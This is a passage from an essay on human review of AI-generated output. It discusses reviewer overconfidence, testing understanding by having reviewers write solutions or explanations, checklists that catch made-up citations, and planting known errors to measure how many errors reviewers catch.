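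Most reviewers, however, have no earlier answer to fall back on. If a reviewer doubts an AI's report, she has to investigate, correct or reject it, all of which take more effort than approving it. The study of AI advice is closer to this situation. It measured whether participants added information that the AI had left out, as a sign of checking. Less confident participants were no more likely to do this, but so few participants did it that a difference would have been hard to detect.

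### Testing understanding instead of asking about it

None of these studies tested whether reviewers had understood a long AI-written report or proof. The teachers compared scores, the fact-checkers judged single claims, and the scientists read short answers about their own papers. Asking reviewers whether they understood would not be enough to establish that they had, because students in earlier experiments felt confident about texts whose contradictions they had missed, and even about texts they had not read.

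An organisation can ask reviewers to show what they have understood instead of relying on their feeling that they understand. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a set of test questions for AI models. Contributors had to write out a solution to each question they submitted, solely to make them think carefully. Neither the models nor the other contributors saw the solutions during the evaluation. In several cases, writing a solution revealed a mistake and led to a corrected answer.

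This is encouraging, but the contributors were checking their own questions, and no comparison group reread the questions without writing solutions. Contributors also found errors, including major ones, when they later discussed each other's questions, so writing a solution evidently had not revealed every error.

A reviewer of AI output could similarly explain the main argument without looking at it, or work out what would change if one of its assumptions were false. The earlier experiments on explaining and answering questions suggest that this would make her confidence more realistic, but there is much less evidence that it would help her find errors. She could fluently explain a wrong argument, or have an AI write the explanation, so someone would still have to question her and judge the answers.

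Checklists and written standards are easier to introduce, and both had promising results here. Scientists using a checklist found made-up citations they had overlooked, and clearer guidelines were associated with better agreement about sources. But a checklist only directs attention to the kinds of error its writers thought of. The scientists also found their 34-question checklist tiring, so reviewers might soon start ticking boxes without checking.

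Employers could also have reviewers write down their own answer before seeing the AI's, or mix known errors into the outputs they review. Dong and colleagues did both in their experiment with teachers. The planted errors let them measure the share of errors the teachers caught, which they could not have learned by asking the teachers how carefully they had checked. Telling reviewers afterwards which errors they had missed would also give them prompt feedback. Dong and colleagues used planted errors only to measure performance, so their experiment does not show whether such feedback would make reviewers more accurate or better at knowing when to doubt themselves.
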